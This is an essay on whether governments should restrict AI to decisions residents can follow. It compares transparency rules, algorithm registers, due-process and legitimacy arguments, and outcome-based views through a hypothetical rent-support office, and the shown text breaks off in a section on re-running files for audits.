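# Should AI-assisted public administration restrict itself to decisions citizens can follow?

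## What it means for a resident to follow a government decision

Public administration is the side of government that applies laws and policies to particular people and places. Its officials grant or refuse benefits, issue permits, open child-protection cases, send out police patrols and plan bus routes. They have used computers for this work for decades, and many now also use artificial intelligence (AI), which is software that scores, sorts, predicts or drafts, often after learning from past cases. Sometimes nobody can explain the result to the person it affects, because the path from that person's data to the result is too complex to trace or because the agency or its supplier keeps it secret. Either kind of system is usually called a black box.

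Some people hold that a public body should use AI only for decisions whose reasons the affected resident can follow. Others think residents are better off with accurate and fair results, even if the system that produces them is hard to explain. Both positions are vague because "follow" and "AI" can each mean several things.

### Three rules that go by the name of transparency

The strictest rule, the restriction, lets a public body use an AI system for a decision only if the affected resident can follow the reasons for that decision. A weaker rule, the duty to explain, lets the body use any system, provided it gives the resident reasons. The weakest rule, the duty to disclose, requires the body to say that it uses a system and describe it in general terms, but not to explain to residents how it decided their own cases.

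People confuse restricting government to AI systems whose decisions can be explained with adding explanations to whatever systems it uses. Barcelona's AI policy, which Yigitcanlar, Corchado Rodriguez and colleagues present as a benchmark for other cities, includes the principle that AI decisions can be explained. That could mean the city should not buy a system whose decisions nobody can explain, which is the restriction or close to it. It could also mean the city should attach an explanation to whatever it buys. A city could therefore adopt the principle without deciding whether to accept the restriction.

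The duty to explain is the least novel of the three. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* that administrative law in most democracies already requires authorities to give reasons for consequential decisions. It is unsettled which reasons count when a machine produced the result, and depending on the answer, the duty to explain can indirectly restrict authorities to decisions citizens can follow. If a court accepts only true reasons, and nobody can get true reasons out of a certain system, the authority cannot lawfully use it.

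Disclosure usually takes the form of an algorithm register, a public list of the systems a government uses. The national register in the Netherlands held 1,421 descriptions in April 2026, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026). Only 18% of countries require anything of the kind, according to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026). Das and Guha (2026) compared 8,368 records covering 72 countries in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*. They found that registers rarely have a field for appeals, risks, legal basis or outside evaluation, which limits their use to somebody with a grievance. A resident who finds the right entry learns that the system exists and roughly what it is for. She needs to know that much before she can ask for reasons, but it falls far short of what she needs to follow a decision.

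### How much AI governments use

Most of what anyone knows about the scale comes from disclosure duties, so the numbers have the same gaps.

In the United States, federal agencies must list their AI uses every year. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, count 710 entries for 2023, 2,133 for 2024 and 3,611 for 2025. This fivefold rise in entries doesn't show that actual use grew fivefold. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425 in 2025, which its spokeswoman attributed to a change in reporting, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The counts also understate total federal use because they exclude the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

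Most of the 3,611 uses also fall outside this dispute. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 445 uses, or 12.3%, that agencies labelled "high-impact", meaning roughly that the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with serious effects on people. Figures in Das and colleagues imply that only about half of those were in operation. By the agencies' own labels, which may not be reliable, the federal systems in operation that seriously affect people's rights, safety or benefits therefore number in the low hundreds.

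New York City also requires its agencies to report their algorithmic tools. The NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) lists 86 tools at 19 agencies for 2025, up from 31 tools at 11 agencies in 2022. The police department reported three, while the housing authority and the departments of buildings and probation reported none. Those figures may well be accurate, but the city relies on agencies to declare their own tools. State auditors raised this weakness in 2026, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

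The evidence on local government elsewhere is thinner. Yigitcanlar, David and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Local Governments*, found 262 uses of AI across 170 local governments, most often in information management, back-office work and transport. They searched the web in January 2024, so the study covers only governments whose use of AI was visible online and can't show how common AI is among local governments at large. In surveys that Yigitcanlar and colleagues ran in Australia, Spain and the US, about half the respondents did not know that their local government used AI. The evidence on national governments is clearer. *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), a report by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found that 35 of the 36 members surveyed use AI somewhere in government, while only 6 keep an open algorithm register. The survey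 covers 2023 and 2024 and does not include the United States or Germany.

### Rules, scores, learned models, plans and agents

In the oldest kind of system, people write fixed rules and the software applies them. Several US states check eligibility for benefits this way, and according to the Dutch Algorithm Register, the Dutch health inspectorate uses a small decision tree to help pick which new care providers to look at first.

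A risk score adds up weighted facts about a case. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect, using a formula whose weights come from past child-welfare records. An auditor can read the formula to see which facts raise a score. Researchers call a model interpretable when it is simple enough for a person to trace how the inputs led to the result.

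More complex models, such as neural networks or large collections of decision trees, also learn patterns from past cases, but the patterns are spread over so many internal steps that even experts cannot trace them. Governments still buy these models because they tend to do better on messy data such as images.

Optimisation programs, by contrast, search a vast number of possible plans for the one that best meets a stated goal. New York's reporting guide lists assigning pupils to schools and dispatching emergency vehicles as examples, and Boston has used such a program for its school buses.

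Some offices use language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. An outside company trains the model on enormous amounts of general text, and the office adapts it with instructions. New York's MyCity chatbot, which ran on such models, wrongly told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. Rystrøm and colleagues use this example to show what happens when an office skips its own testing. An agent is a language model that can also take actions, such as querying databases and filling in forms, and go on to the next step by itself. Estonia is rebuilding its government assistant, Bürokratt, along these lines.

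Knowing the kind of system is not enough to tell whether a resident can follow it. Even fixed rules can be impossible for anyone to follow when thousands of them interact. Rystrøm and colleagues use "glass-box" to describe learned models that experts can inspect, but this may not help a resident who does not know what a regression coefficient is.

### Deciding and helping to decide

In an automated decision, the system settles the case without a person. In decision support, the system supplies a score, a flag or a draft, and an official acts on it. There are degrees between the two. The NYC Office of Technology and Innovation illustrates four levels of autonomy using a score for how badly a resident needs supportive services. At the lowest level, a case manager sees the score among other information and may ignore it. At the second, she confirms the score or replaces it with her own rating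 before she decides. At the third, the score stands unless a manager overrides it and writes down why, so she has to give a reason for disagreeing with the score but not for accepting it. At the highest level, the software enrols anyone whose score is above a threshold.

The federal "high-impact" label depends on this same distinction through the words "principal basis", which officials struggle to apply. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI rules, told FedScoop that it "can be really hard to tell" whether a system is the principal basis for something, and that it would be much easier to ask whether the system plays any part in the decision. Das and colleagues provide decent evidence of this difficulty. They found that two agencies listed PATTERN, a score for the risk that a prisoner reoffends, but only one labelled it high-impact.

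Tools that sort cases into a queue are the hardest to classify. The US Social Security Administration uses one model to identify disability claims that look very likely to succeed, so that staff can decide them quickly, and others to flag claims for closer review. When such a tool counts as mere support, a person still makes the final decision. But as Das and colleagues point out, the sorting has already affected which claims get quick approval and which get scrutiny by the time a person reviews them. They also note that the 2025 federal questionnaire dropped the question of whether an AI can act without direct human involvement, so outsiders now have less information about this.

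### One benefits office, four ways to choose

A hypothetical benefits office that pays rent support receives 4,000 applications a month and has the staff to investigate 200. An investigation means a home visit and six weeks without payment. One applicant, Mara, declared an income of 1,400 a month, but the tax office recorded 1,600. She moved flat in the spring, and one payslip is missing from her file. The office selects her for investigation, and what she can check about that decision depends on how the office made it.

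Suppose its rule is to investigate whenever declared income falls more than 10% below the tax record. Mara's gap is 200 out of 1,600, or 12.5%, which she can check by hand. She may notice that the tax record still includes a weekend job she gave up in March, and say so. Or she can accept the calculation and challenge the rule. But she can't tell from her own letter how the rule affects other people. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses benefits after six months of unemployment, which is easy to understand but may still exclude women on maternity leave. Finding such effects requires an audit, in which someone other than the operator tests the results over many cases.

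Now suppose the office uses a points score. An income gap counts 3 points, a move within the past year 2 and a missing payslip 1, and the office investigates anyone with 6 or more. Mara has exactly 6. If she had handed in the payslip, she would have had 5 and the office would not have investigated her. A statement like this, about what would have had to be different, is a counterfactual explanation, and here Mara can verify it herself. But she can't tell from the points table why a move counts 2 points. Perhaps people who had moved turned up often among past fraud cases, but past investigators chose whom to look at, so the weights may reflect their habits. And if the office keeps the table secret to stop people gaming it, the score is a black box to her, however simple it is.

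In the third version, a learned model made of several hundred decision trees reads 150 items from Mara's file and returns a score of 0.83. The office investigates anyone who scores above 0.80. Nobody can trace how the model reached the score, so a second program estimates which items mattered most, and the office lists them in its letter: a recent move, an income gap and the length of an earlier claim. Mara can check whether these three facts are right, but not whether they drove the score, because this after-the-fact explanation is an approximation made by a separate method. A counterfactual test would give her better evidence. It would change the date of her move in the file and run the model again to see whether the score drops below 0.80. Only someone with access to the model can do that, so she needs the office, a court or an auditor to do it for her.

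In the last version, the office gives Mara's file to a language model and asks whether to investigate her, and why. The model returns a yes and a paragraph about deposits in her bank statements that do not fit her declared income. This is probably the most readable of the four letters. Mara can check the paragraph against her statements, and if there are no such deposits, she has a strong complaint. If the deposits are there, she still does not know whether they are why the office picked her, and another applicant with the same deposits might not have been investigated. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that the reasons a language model writes need not reflect the actual basis of its output, and that their fluency makes them persuasive anyway.

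The restriction would allow the income rule. It would also allow the points score if the office publishes the table and Mara can make sense of the weights, but it would forbid the other two versions. The duty to explain would allow all four, at least until somebody asks whether the explanations are true. The duty to disclose would require only an entry in a register. But in every version the system only chooses whom to investigate, and an official then decides about the rent support. If the restriction covers only automated decisions, it applies to none of these versions, even though Mara still waits six weeks for her money.

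New York City has an office much like this one. The city's children's services agency uses a tool to rank open child-protection investigations by predicted risk of severe harm, and a quality team reviews about 3,000 of roughly 50,000 a year from the top of the list. The city classifies the tool in its lowest category of autonomy.

### Four things a resident might want to follow

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) notes in its discussion of algorithm registers that a request for transparency doesn't specify what officials should show, to whom, how or for what purpose. Mara could want any of four things.

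Most obviously, the resident may want to know the reason in her own case, which is that her figures did not match. She may also want the general rule, so she can see whether the office treats everybody with a 12.5% gap the same way. The aims and trade-offs behind the rule may matter to her too. Perhaps the office chose a threshold of 10% because 5% would have produced 600 investigations a month, most of them of honest people, and it had staff for 200. Somebody weighed missed fraud against needless home visits, and the rule itself doesn't show how. Finally, she may want to know who is responsible, whether that is the caseworker, the manager who set the threshold, the agency or the company that built the software. In the US federal government, Brookings finds that contractors were involved in 72% of the deployed uses for which agencies gave details.

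Mara can have some of these without the others. A letter can state the reason and leave out the rule. A black-box system can have published aims and error rates and a named director who answers for it, and still not give Mara the reason for the decision in her case. The restriction is mostly about the reason and the rule. Writers who care more about scrutability, meaning how far courts, elected bodies and the public can understand what an administration does, put more weight on aims and responsibility, and may accept systems that Mara herself cannot follow.

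The word "legibility" causes some confusion because the political scientist James C. Scott used it in the opposite sense in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), to describe how the state made society readable to itself, with fixed surnames, land maps and standard measures, so that it could tax and conscript people. The two kinds of legibility can conflict. Mara can follow the income rule because the office has first reduced her household to two numbers. A rule that included her irregular shifts, and the brother who pays part of the rent in some months, might treat her better but would be harder for her to check.

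## Why some hold that residents are owed reasons they can follow

Some writers think the office owes Mara reasons she can follow, even if a rule that is harder to check might treat her better. They argue that she needs to know the reasons for the decision to contest it, and the rules to plan her life. They add that the public must be able to see whether officials use their power properly, and that people no longer govern themselves if they don't understand how their government makes decisions.

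These arguments are easy to accept when a system makes mistakes, so it helps to test them on a correct decision. Suppose the office lets its model of several hundred decision trees end people's rent support, with no official deciding the case. The income limit is 1,500 a month. The model ends Mara's support, and nobody can trace how it reached that decision. A year later, a thorough check finds that she had been earning 1,600 all along. Does she still have a complaint?

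### Nobody can contest what they cannot understand

In the United States, an agency that takes away something important, such as a person's benefits, must tell her and give her a chance to object. Lawyers call this due process. Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, argued that automated systems were making this protection worthless. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person whose benefits the government ends has a right to notice and a hearing.
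2. A hearing is little use to someone who doesn't know the grounds for the decision.
3. Some automated systems give no grounds and keep no record from which anyone could reconstruct them.
4. So an agency that relies on such a system denies people a real hearing, even if it holds one.

The National Health Law Program's *Principles for Fairer, More Responsive Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2023) argues that people who claim benefits need to know the reasons for a decision to judge whether to appeal and on what grounds. Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, describe an Arkansas program that cut an amputee's home care because he had no "foot problems". That reason is easy to refute, but only for someone who knows it was the reason.

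Even a claimant who gets a hearing may struggle, because hearing officers tend to presume that the computer is right. An expert witness could explain what the system did, but Citron thinks courts would usually refuse to require one. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case, courts weigh the benefit of an extra safeguard against its cost. If an expert charges 20,000 and Mara's claim is worth 4,000, the expense seems wasteful. But if the same fault has cost 299 other people the same amount, one expert report could help all 300 recover a total of 1.2 million. Citron argues that the test handles this comparison badly, since the cost comes all at once and the benefit builds up over many cases.

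She also found that programmers change rules when they translate them into code, usually without meaning to. Colorado's benefits system cut off breast cancer patients from Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, using income and asset limits that no law authorised. US agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments, but nobody can comment on a rule that exists only in the software. If such a rule decided Mara's case, she would know neither the rule nor the reason for her own decision.

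All this supports a duty to explain, which has the same effect as the restriction when nobody can recover the true grounds for a system's decisions. But the argument covers only decisions that carry a right to a hearing, and setting a bus timetable does not. Citron did not propose banning such systems. She wanted the rules in the code to be more open and accurate, and she wanted inquisitorial quality control, in which officials look for faults themselves, to partly replace what hearings no longer provide.

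In the test case, Mara can complain that the office took her money without letting her examine its reasons, when neither she nor the office could know that the model was right. I think that is a real complaint if a hearing has any value apart from its outcome, but the usual remedy is a new hearing, which she would lose.

The argument rests mostly on the other people who get the same letter but are not over the limit, since nobody can tell in advance who they are. If outside tests of the model caught more mistakes than hearings do, the due process argument would be a reason to prefer the tests.

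Calo and Citron later added an argument that depends less on mistakes. Legislatures give agencies power because agencies are supposed to have expertise and adapt to circumstances. In the Arkansas case, officials admitted in court that they did not know how their system worked and had missed errors that the people suing them found. An agency that does not understand its own system has given up the expertise that justified its power. On this view, something is wrong even when the model is right about Mara, but the complaint is mainly that of the legislature and the public, who trusted the office to know what it was doing.

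This argument requires officials to understand their tools but has much less bearing on residents. A formula that only the office's statisticians can read would meet that requirement. Expertise can also take more than one form. An office that has tested a model on thousands of past cases knows something useful about it, even if it can't trace how the model reached any single result. Calo and Citron would let agencies use new technology, but want them to choose tools that add to their expertise.

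### Knowing the rules in advance

In 2009, Washington, D.C., introduced a model to rate its schoolteachers and used the ratings to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and the contractor kept it secret, so teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. The teachers who remained could not tell how to avoid being fired themselves.

Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, uses this case to argue for more than a fair hearing. Her first premise is that people have a strong interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, which means having a say in the rules, planning around them, and getting mistakes and unfairness corrected. This interest is strongest in institutions that people cannot avoid and that have authority over them, such as a welfare office. Her second premise is that opaque decisions threaten this interest and that explanations protect it better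 than the alternatives. Her third is that the drawbacks of providing explanations are tolerable. If all three premises hold, people have a right to explanations.

One objection to the second premise is that audits can uncover unfair treatment without explaining anything to the people concerned. Vredenburgh answers with the case of Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder who learned from a friend that he had scored "red" on employers' personality tests. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants with the same evidence would not have known what to do with it. They would have needed to know why the employer thought the test mattered, so Vredenburgh wants explanations to include the reasons for a rule as well as the rule itself.

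Because of the third premise, Vredenburgh accepts that a tailored explanation for everyone would cost too much. She settles for a general description of the rules, the reasons for them, and what people usually have to do to satisfy them, along with free experts to help people use this information. When Indiana tried automating welfare eligibility, applicants received notices of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which document or signature was missing. Vredenburgh's standard is therefore that Mara can follow the decision with help.

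How strict a rule this supports depends on what is at stake. The right does not apply to minor decisions. For serious decisions that impose harms or settle entitlements, it rules out opaque procedures that give people no chance to understand how to comply. For serious decisions that hand out opportunities, such as jobs, Vredenburgh accepts more abstract explanations. Rent support is an entitlement, so she comes close to endorsing the restriction in that case, and she supports it more directly than the other writers in this section.

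Mara's complaint in the test case then depends on what the office had published. If she knew about the limit of 1,500 and the model only worked out her income, she could have planned around it. If the office had told her only that a model decides, she had no way to know whether an extra shift or another move would make her lose the support. In that case she has a complaint even though the result was correct, because she still has to plan for next year.

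The argument is most open to challenge on whether anyone can supply the explanations. Vredenburgh relies partly on techniques that build a simple model to imitate a complex one, and she thinks such explanations are possible and take few resources to produce. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, replies that the explanations people have reason to want are difficult, perhaps impossible, to extract from automated systems. She would judge the systems by their outcomes. Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue in *No right to an explanation* (2025) that a general right to explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

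Taylor's point can support either side, though. Vredenburgh agrees that a false explanation is useless or harmful, since people will change their behaviour for nothing. Her argument implies that an office should stop using a system to decide entitlements if nobody can get true explanations out of it.

### Power that the public can check

A town appoints 1,000 litter constables by a secret random draw and keeps no record of their names. One of them orders you to pick up some litter that you didn't drop. She may be a genuine constable, but she can't prove it and you can't check. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, uses this story to suggest that the town has failed to give her any authority at all. His general argument has four steps:

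1. Good results are not enough to justify power over other people. Officials must also keep to known rules and limits, and they need the public's authorisation.
2. Officials meet these conditions only if the people who authorise them can find out whether they do.
3. People can find out only if officials can explain how decisions come about and who makes them.
4. So officials who exercise power through AI must be able to explain their systems to the public.

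The second step is the most open to doubt. An official who secretly follows every rule might seem to be acting legitimately, even if nobody can know it. Lazar answers that limits on power exist partly to keep citizens the equals of those who govern them, and that citizens lack that equality if they cannot tell whether officials treat them as equals. This argument is persuasive for a government that works entirely in secret, but less so for one opaque tool in an otherwise open office, and Lazar accepts that legitimacy comes in degrees.

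He thinks officials owe these explanations mainly to the political community, and only secondarily to Mara. They need not explain every decision, as long as they could do so on request. They may also explain the system as a whole. The explanation has to be good enough for a reasonably competent citizen. If publishing it would help people game the system, officials can sometimes give it to elected representatives instead.

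Lazar still asks that the public be able to learn which rules a system applies, what data it learned from and which people shaped the result. People should also be able to learn whether changing an irrelevant fact, such as a person's race, changes the outcome, and whether a tiny change in the data would reverse it. Algorithm registers rarely include this much detail. But an office could run several of these tests on the tree model without being able to trace how the model reached any one result. Lazar's argument therefore supports a duty to explain systems to the public, which is stronger than the duty to disclose and weaker than the restriction.

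His answer to the test case is that when a decision has good grounds, the person affected will often have no valid complaint, but everybody else clearly will. The office can now justify ending Mara's support, because she earned 1,600 and the limit was 1,500. But that fact may have played no part in the model's result. If the office was right about her only by luck, thousands of other applicants are at risk, and the public has no way of knowing.

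One objection is that most patients would take a drug that works over one that doctors can explain. Lazar replies that doctors can test drugs in trials, that patients usually have good reason to trust their doctors, and that doctors and patients both want the patient to get better. Public agencies often can't offer any of this. An office under pressure to save money has somewhat different goals from Mara's, and some predictions about people have no clear right answer to test against. Lazar's reply also implies that an opaque tool is easier to tolerate where a government can test it thoroughly and shares its residents' goal.

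Abiri (2026) makes a more practical version of the argument in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*. He uses "legitimacy" to mean the public's belief that those in power exercise it rightfully, and he argues that even accurate decisions look arbitrary to people who cannot tell why a system acted. Where nobody can explain individual results, he would accept published principles for the system, short letters giving reasons for serious decisions, and a review for people who object. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Jake Stone and Brent Mittelstadt warn against equating public acceptance with legitimacy. A survey in which residents happily accepted unexplained decisions would therefore be evidence against Abiri's claim but not against Lazar's.

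### Good results that nobody understands

Amazon has stored goods in some of its warehouses wherever a shelf has room, so very different products sit side by side. This saves space and time, and the workers know its purpose, but they can't find anything without directions from the software. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher fears that something similar could happen to public decisions, as governments adopt one useful system after another until people can no longer understand or take part in how they are governed. He uses "algocracy" to mean government organised around algorithms.

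Danaher argues that public decision-making is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both, so he concludes that it threatens legitimacy. He adapts the argument from the philosopher David Estlund's objection to epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. Estlund holds that even if wiser people would reach better decisions, they must be able to justify their rule with reasons that others can understand.

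Danaher argues that understanding a system takes more than a general idea of its purpose. In his view, it is not enough for taxpayers to know that a program picks out likely tax evaders, because a government that respects them as equals must let them examine the factors that lead the program to pick someone. They don't need every technical detail. A register entry would not meet this standard, and neither would published aims and error rates, so Danaher's position is close to the restriction.

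Yet he doubts that governments should adopt it everywhere. He judges procedures by their results as well as by how they treat people, and he thinks algorithms may catch tax evasion that understaffed agencies miss. Careful designers might also make them less biased than officials. He considers a law that allows only interpretable methods, but expects it to sacrifice some of these gains, though the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes that trade-off. He also expects companies and agencies to resist such a law. His argument establishes that opacity is a drawback, but one that a large enough benefit could outweigh.

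Danaher assumes good results from the start, so the correct result does not answer Mara's complaint. She can still say the office exercised power over her without letting her examine the basis for it. Lazar defends a similar idea with the example of a man who bases every decision on his horoscope and, by chance, does very well. He governs his own life less than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right.

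The comparison doesn't fit a well-tested model, whose good results are not luck. A closer parallel is a patient who follows proven medical advice without understanding it, and many people would not think her any less in charge of her life. Danaher and Lazar can still point out that a government acts in its citizens' name and can force them to comply, while a doctor ordinarily only advises. That gives citizens a stronger reason to want to understand its decisions, but it doesn't show how much accuracy they should give up for that understanding.

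### Judges, tax codes and experts

Most people cannot follow the tax code, a judge's reasoning about pension law or the medical report behind a disability decision, yet few conclude that the tax office and the courts have no right to decide. If citizens can accept decisions they cannot follow, it seems odd to demand that they be able to follow software.

Danaher raises the objection himself, since any human review of algorithms would give power to the few people able to read them. He replies that societies accept dependence on experts as a compromise to get good results, and that they should overcome it if they can. He adds that data-mining may widen the gap between experts and everyone else. His reply is consistent, but it commits him to seeing the tax code as a problem too.

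A more persuasive reply is that people have recourse when they don't understand an expert. A judge writes down her reasons, Mara's lawyer can look for the weak points, and a higher court can overturn the ruling. An accountant can work through the tax code for Mara. Lazar answers the claim that human officials are just as opaque as machines by noting that officials can say what evidence they used, which procedure they followed and whether they treated like cases alike, without anyone having to read their minds. The free experts that Vredenburgh proposes would help people who can't afford a lawyer or an accountant. None of these helpers could find out why the tree model ended Mara's support, because the office and its supplier don't know either.

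This reply separates the tax code from the black box, but it also weakens the case for the strict version of the restriction. The tax code is tolerable because someone acting for Mara can follow it, even if she can't. By the same standard, the office could use a formula she finds baffling if an independent expert could trace her result and explain it to her. A named director who answers for the tree model would not be enough, since he couldn't trace her result either.

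## Why others would judge government by its results

If someone acting for Mara must be able to trace her result, the office has to give up the tree model even if the model makes fewer mistakes than the staff. Some legal scholars and philosophers think giving it up would hurt the people the rule is meant to help. They would let an office use whatever system decides best, as long as the office tests the results.

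They find the test case easy, because Mara was over the limit and her support should have ended. They worry more about the claimant who was under the limit and lost her support anyway, and they would choose the system that wrongly ends support for the fewest people.

### Wrong decisions and long queues

Coglianese and Lai, in *Assessing Automated Administration*, trace many errors and biases in public administration to how people think and how groups decide, and they connect some of them to major tragedies. A model therefore has to perform better than officials do now, including when they are tired. Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, suggests that responsible use of machine learning might serve expertise and democratic accountability better than the present system does.

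Suppose the tree model gets 4% of applications wrong and the best model a claimant could follow gets 6% wrong. With 4,000 applications a month, the restriction would cause 80 extra mistakes a month, or 960 a year. Some would be payments to people over the limit. Others would be refusals to people who can't pay their rent without the money, and a clear explanation would not help them much. These rates are illustrative, and Rudin would expect a smaller gap or none.

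Delay also harms applicants. Suppose caseworkers can decide only 3,600 of the 4,000 applications that arrive each month. The backlog grows by 400 a month, and after a year 4,800 people are waiting. If the tree model can safely approve the 1,000 clearest cases each month by itself, 3,000 remain for the staff, who can then clear the backlog in eight months. Few people who apply for rent support have savings to live on while they wait.

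Most of this gain comes from using software at all, though, which the restriction allows. A simple income rule approves applications just as fast. If the rule could safely approve 700 a month, the backlog would take 16 months to clear instead of eight. If it could safely approve only 300, the backlog would keep growing. The loss from the restriction is the difference between the two systems' results, which an office can estimate by trying both on its own past cases.

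Coglianese and Lehr (2017), in *Regulating by Robot*, expect machine learning to save agencies time and money and to reduce mistakes. But they infer its accuracy largely from its success in other settings, and they expect some of the savings to come from holding fewer hearings. Neither point shows that claimants would wait less. Researchers would have to compare waiting times in otherwise similar offices with and without a model to find out, because an office that buys software may also hire staff or simplify its forms.

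### What US law requires by way of reasons

Citron complained that a hearing is little use to someone who doesn't know the grounds for a decision. Coglianese and Lehr reply that US law has never required agencies to give very full grounds. In *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019), they separate public access to what the government holds, such as code and data, from the government's ability to say why it acted. An office can solve the first problem by publishing its secret points table. The tree model raises the second, because it stays hard to explain even after the office has published everything.

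An agency can make some decisions without giving reasons. The Supreme Court lets agencies choose whom to inspect or target, unless they choose on discriminatory grounds. So a federal agency would not have to explain why it had picked Mara for investigation, though it might have to explain stopping her payments. It could probably also keep its method of choosing her secret.

When an agency takes away a benefit, it must state its reasons, but the Supreme Court has said they need not amount to a full opinion. Judges reviewing an agency's action under the Administrative Procedure Act ask whether it was arbitrary, and they defer most on technical predictions. Coglianese and Lehr cite legal scholar Adrian Vermeule's finding that the Supreme Court had upheld the agency in over 90% of 64 arbitrariness cases since 1982. Judges also ordinarily may not probe an official's thinking, and Coglianese and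 Lehr argue that they therefore don't need to see inside a model either.

In their view, an agency could let a black box decide Mara's case if it disclosed four things:

- what the model predicts and what goal its designers set for it
- the data the agency holds on her, so that she can correct it
- how often the model was wrong on test cases
- evidence that the software ran properly on her case

People who would judge government by its results compare the AI model to a thermometer. An inspector who penalises someone for storing food too warm has to show that the thermometer is accurate and that he used it correctly, and that is generally enough.

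Such a system can still fail because of secrecy. A federal court in Texas let Houston teachers take their complaint to a jury because they had no way to verify the scores that put their jobs at risk. Coglianese and Lehr think agencies can mostly avoid this problem by writing better contracts with their suppliers.

The thermometer comparison works best when the reading can be checked another way. A cook who distrusts the inspector's thermometer can fetch her own. Mara can similarly bring her payslips to a hearing. If her income is under the limit, she can win without knowing anything about the model, provided the hearing officer applies the limit and ignores the score.

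A forecast is harder to challenge. Coglianese and Lehr give the example of a regulator that shuts down a pipeline because a model predicts it will fail. The operator may have no physical evidence that the pipeline is safe, so it has to challenge the model instead. A claimant whom a model scores as likely to cheat has the same problem, but has no engineers to help examine the model.

Courts accept forecasts that nobody can check yet. In *Alaska v. Lubchenco* (2011), the state challenged the federal listing of Cook Inlet beluga whales as endangered. The agency's model estimated a 26% risk of extinction within 100 years, and Alaska objected that the agency had not explained why it chose that model from 31 candidates. The court upheld the decision because outside scientists had reviewed the model, it fitted the observed decline, and nobody had proposed anything better. Coglianese and Lehr point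 out that an agency could meet all these conditions with a black-box model. But the whale model used traditional statistics, and researchers from Alaska's own fish and game department had taken part in the review. Few benefit claimants could get that kind of help. Coglianese and Lehr accept that most claimants, and most of their lawyers, couldn't examine a model properly, and suggest bringing in neutral statisticians.

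### How many mistakes are acceptable

Because the *Mathews* test weighs safeguards against their cost, a very accurate model could justify fewer hearings. In *Mathews*, officials had reversed about 3.3% of decisions on appeal, and the Court thought this rate low enough to let them stop disability benefits without a prior hearing. A later court accepted a rate of 4.4%. Courts have objected to rates of 50% and above, but Coglianese and Lehr found no clear line between these extremes. One court called 19% a slight risk, while another opinion treated less than 12% as a high one.

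These figures count only the mistakes that people successfully appealed. Suppose the office ends support for 1,000 people and is wrong about 120 of them. If only 30 appeal and win, the reversal rate is 3%, about the same as in *Mathews*, while the true error rate is 12%. Coglianese and Lehr acknowledge the problem and suggest a waiting period between the model's prediction and the loss of a benefit. People could then ask for a hearing and the agency could learn how often they win, though it would still learn nothing about those who don't ask.

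Coglianese and Lehr make a larger concession about welfare. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that welfare recipients must be able to appear in person before the official who decides whether to end their benefits. They think this ruling might still prevent states from relying on machine learning to make such decisions. Their legal case is therefore weakest for people like Mara.

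### Officials cannot fully explain themselves either

The philosopher John Zerilli and three co-authors argued in 2019 that critics of opaque AI apply a double standard. In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill reduces their argument to two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if so, people are wrong to demand that it be more transparent.

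Evidence from psychology supports the first premise. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters 2022) describes an experiment in which people chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter secretly swapped the pictures and asked them to justify their choice. Most didn't notice, and sincerely gave reasons for choosing a face they had turned down. In the same way, a caseworker might refuse a man because she disliked him on sight and honestly believe that a missing payslip decided it. Her letter would then be no more accurate than the one the office attaches to the tree model's score, yet the restriction would stop the office from using the model while still allowing her to decide.

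But a caseworker who applies an income limit has much less room for self-deception than someone comparing faces. The experiment is more relevant to decisions that call for judgment, such as whether a claimant is telling the truth.

Peters accepts that people often misreport their reasons, but he thinks the argument leaves out that people tend to hold themselves to the reasons they give. If the caseworker tells Mara that the missing payslip was the problem, the caseworker will feel some pressure to approve her once it arrives, and to treat the next applicant the same way. A program that writes explanations for the tree model doesn't change how the model scores people. The office could force the model to stick to the stated reasons, but then it would have a model people can follow. Peters claims only that holding themselves to their reasons sometimes makes people more transparent than AI, and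 he allows that AI may still be more accurate overall.

Hill attacks the second premise, arguing that people's hidden reasoning is at least familiar, because it is much alike from person to person and their prejudices are predictable. AI systems vary widely and change fast, so they may discriminate in new ways that are harder to detect. This risk is a reason to test them more thoroughly, which people who judge by results already want to do. It supports the restriction only if the tests would miss the unfamiliar failures, and they may well miss some, because testers look for problems they have thought of.

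Mara can also question an official. This is less useful in court than it sounds, because judges rarely allow anyone to probe officials' thinking. But in a welfare hearing of the kind *Goldberg* requires, she can speak to the person who will decide and cross-examine witnesses against her. If she points out something the official has overlooked, he can change his mind on the spot.

### Running the same file twice

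The most persuasive argument for judging government by its results is that software can decide the same case twice. An auditor can take 1,000 old files, change only the applicants' nationality and run the model again. If 60 decisions change, she has found discrimination and knows whose cases it affected. Nobody can do this properly with a caseworker, who may remember the first file or guess the purpose of the second.

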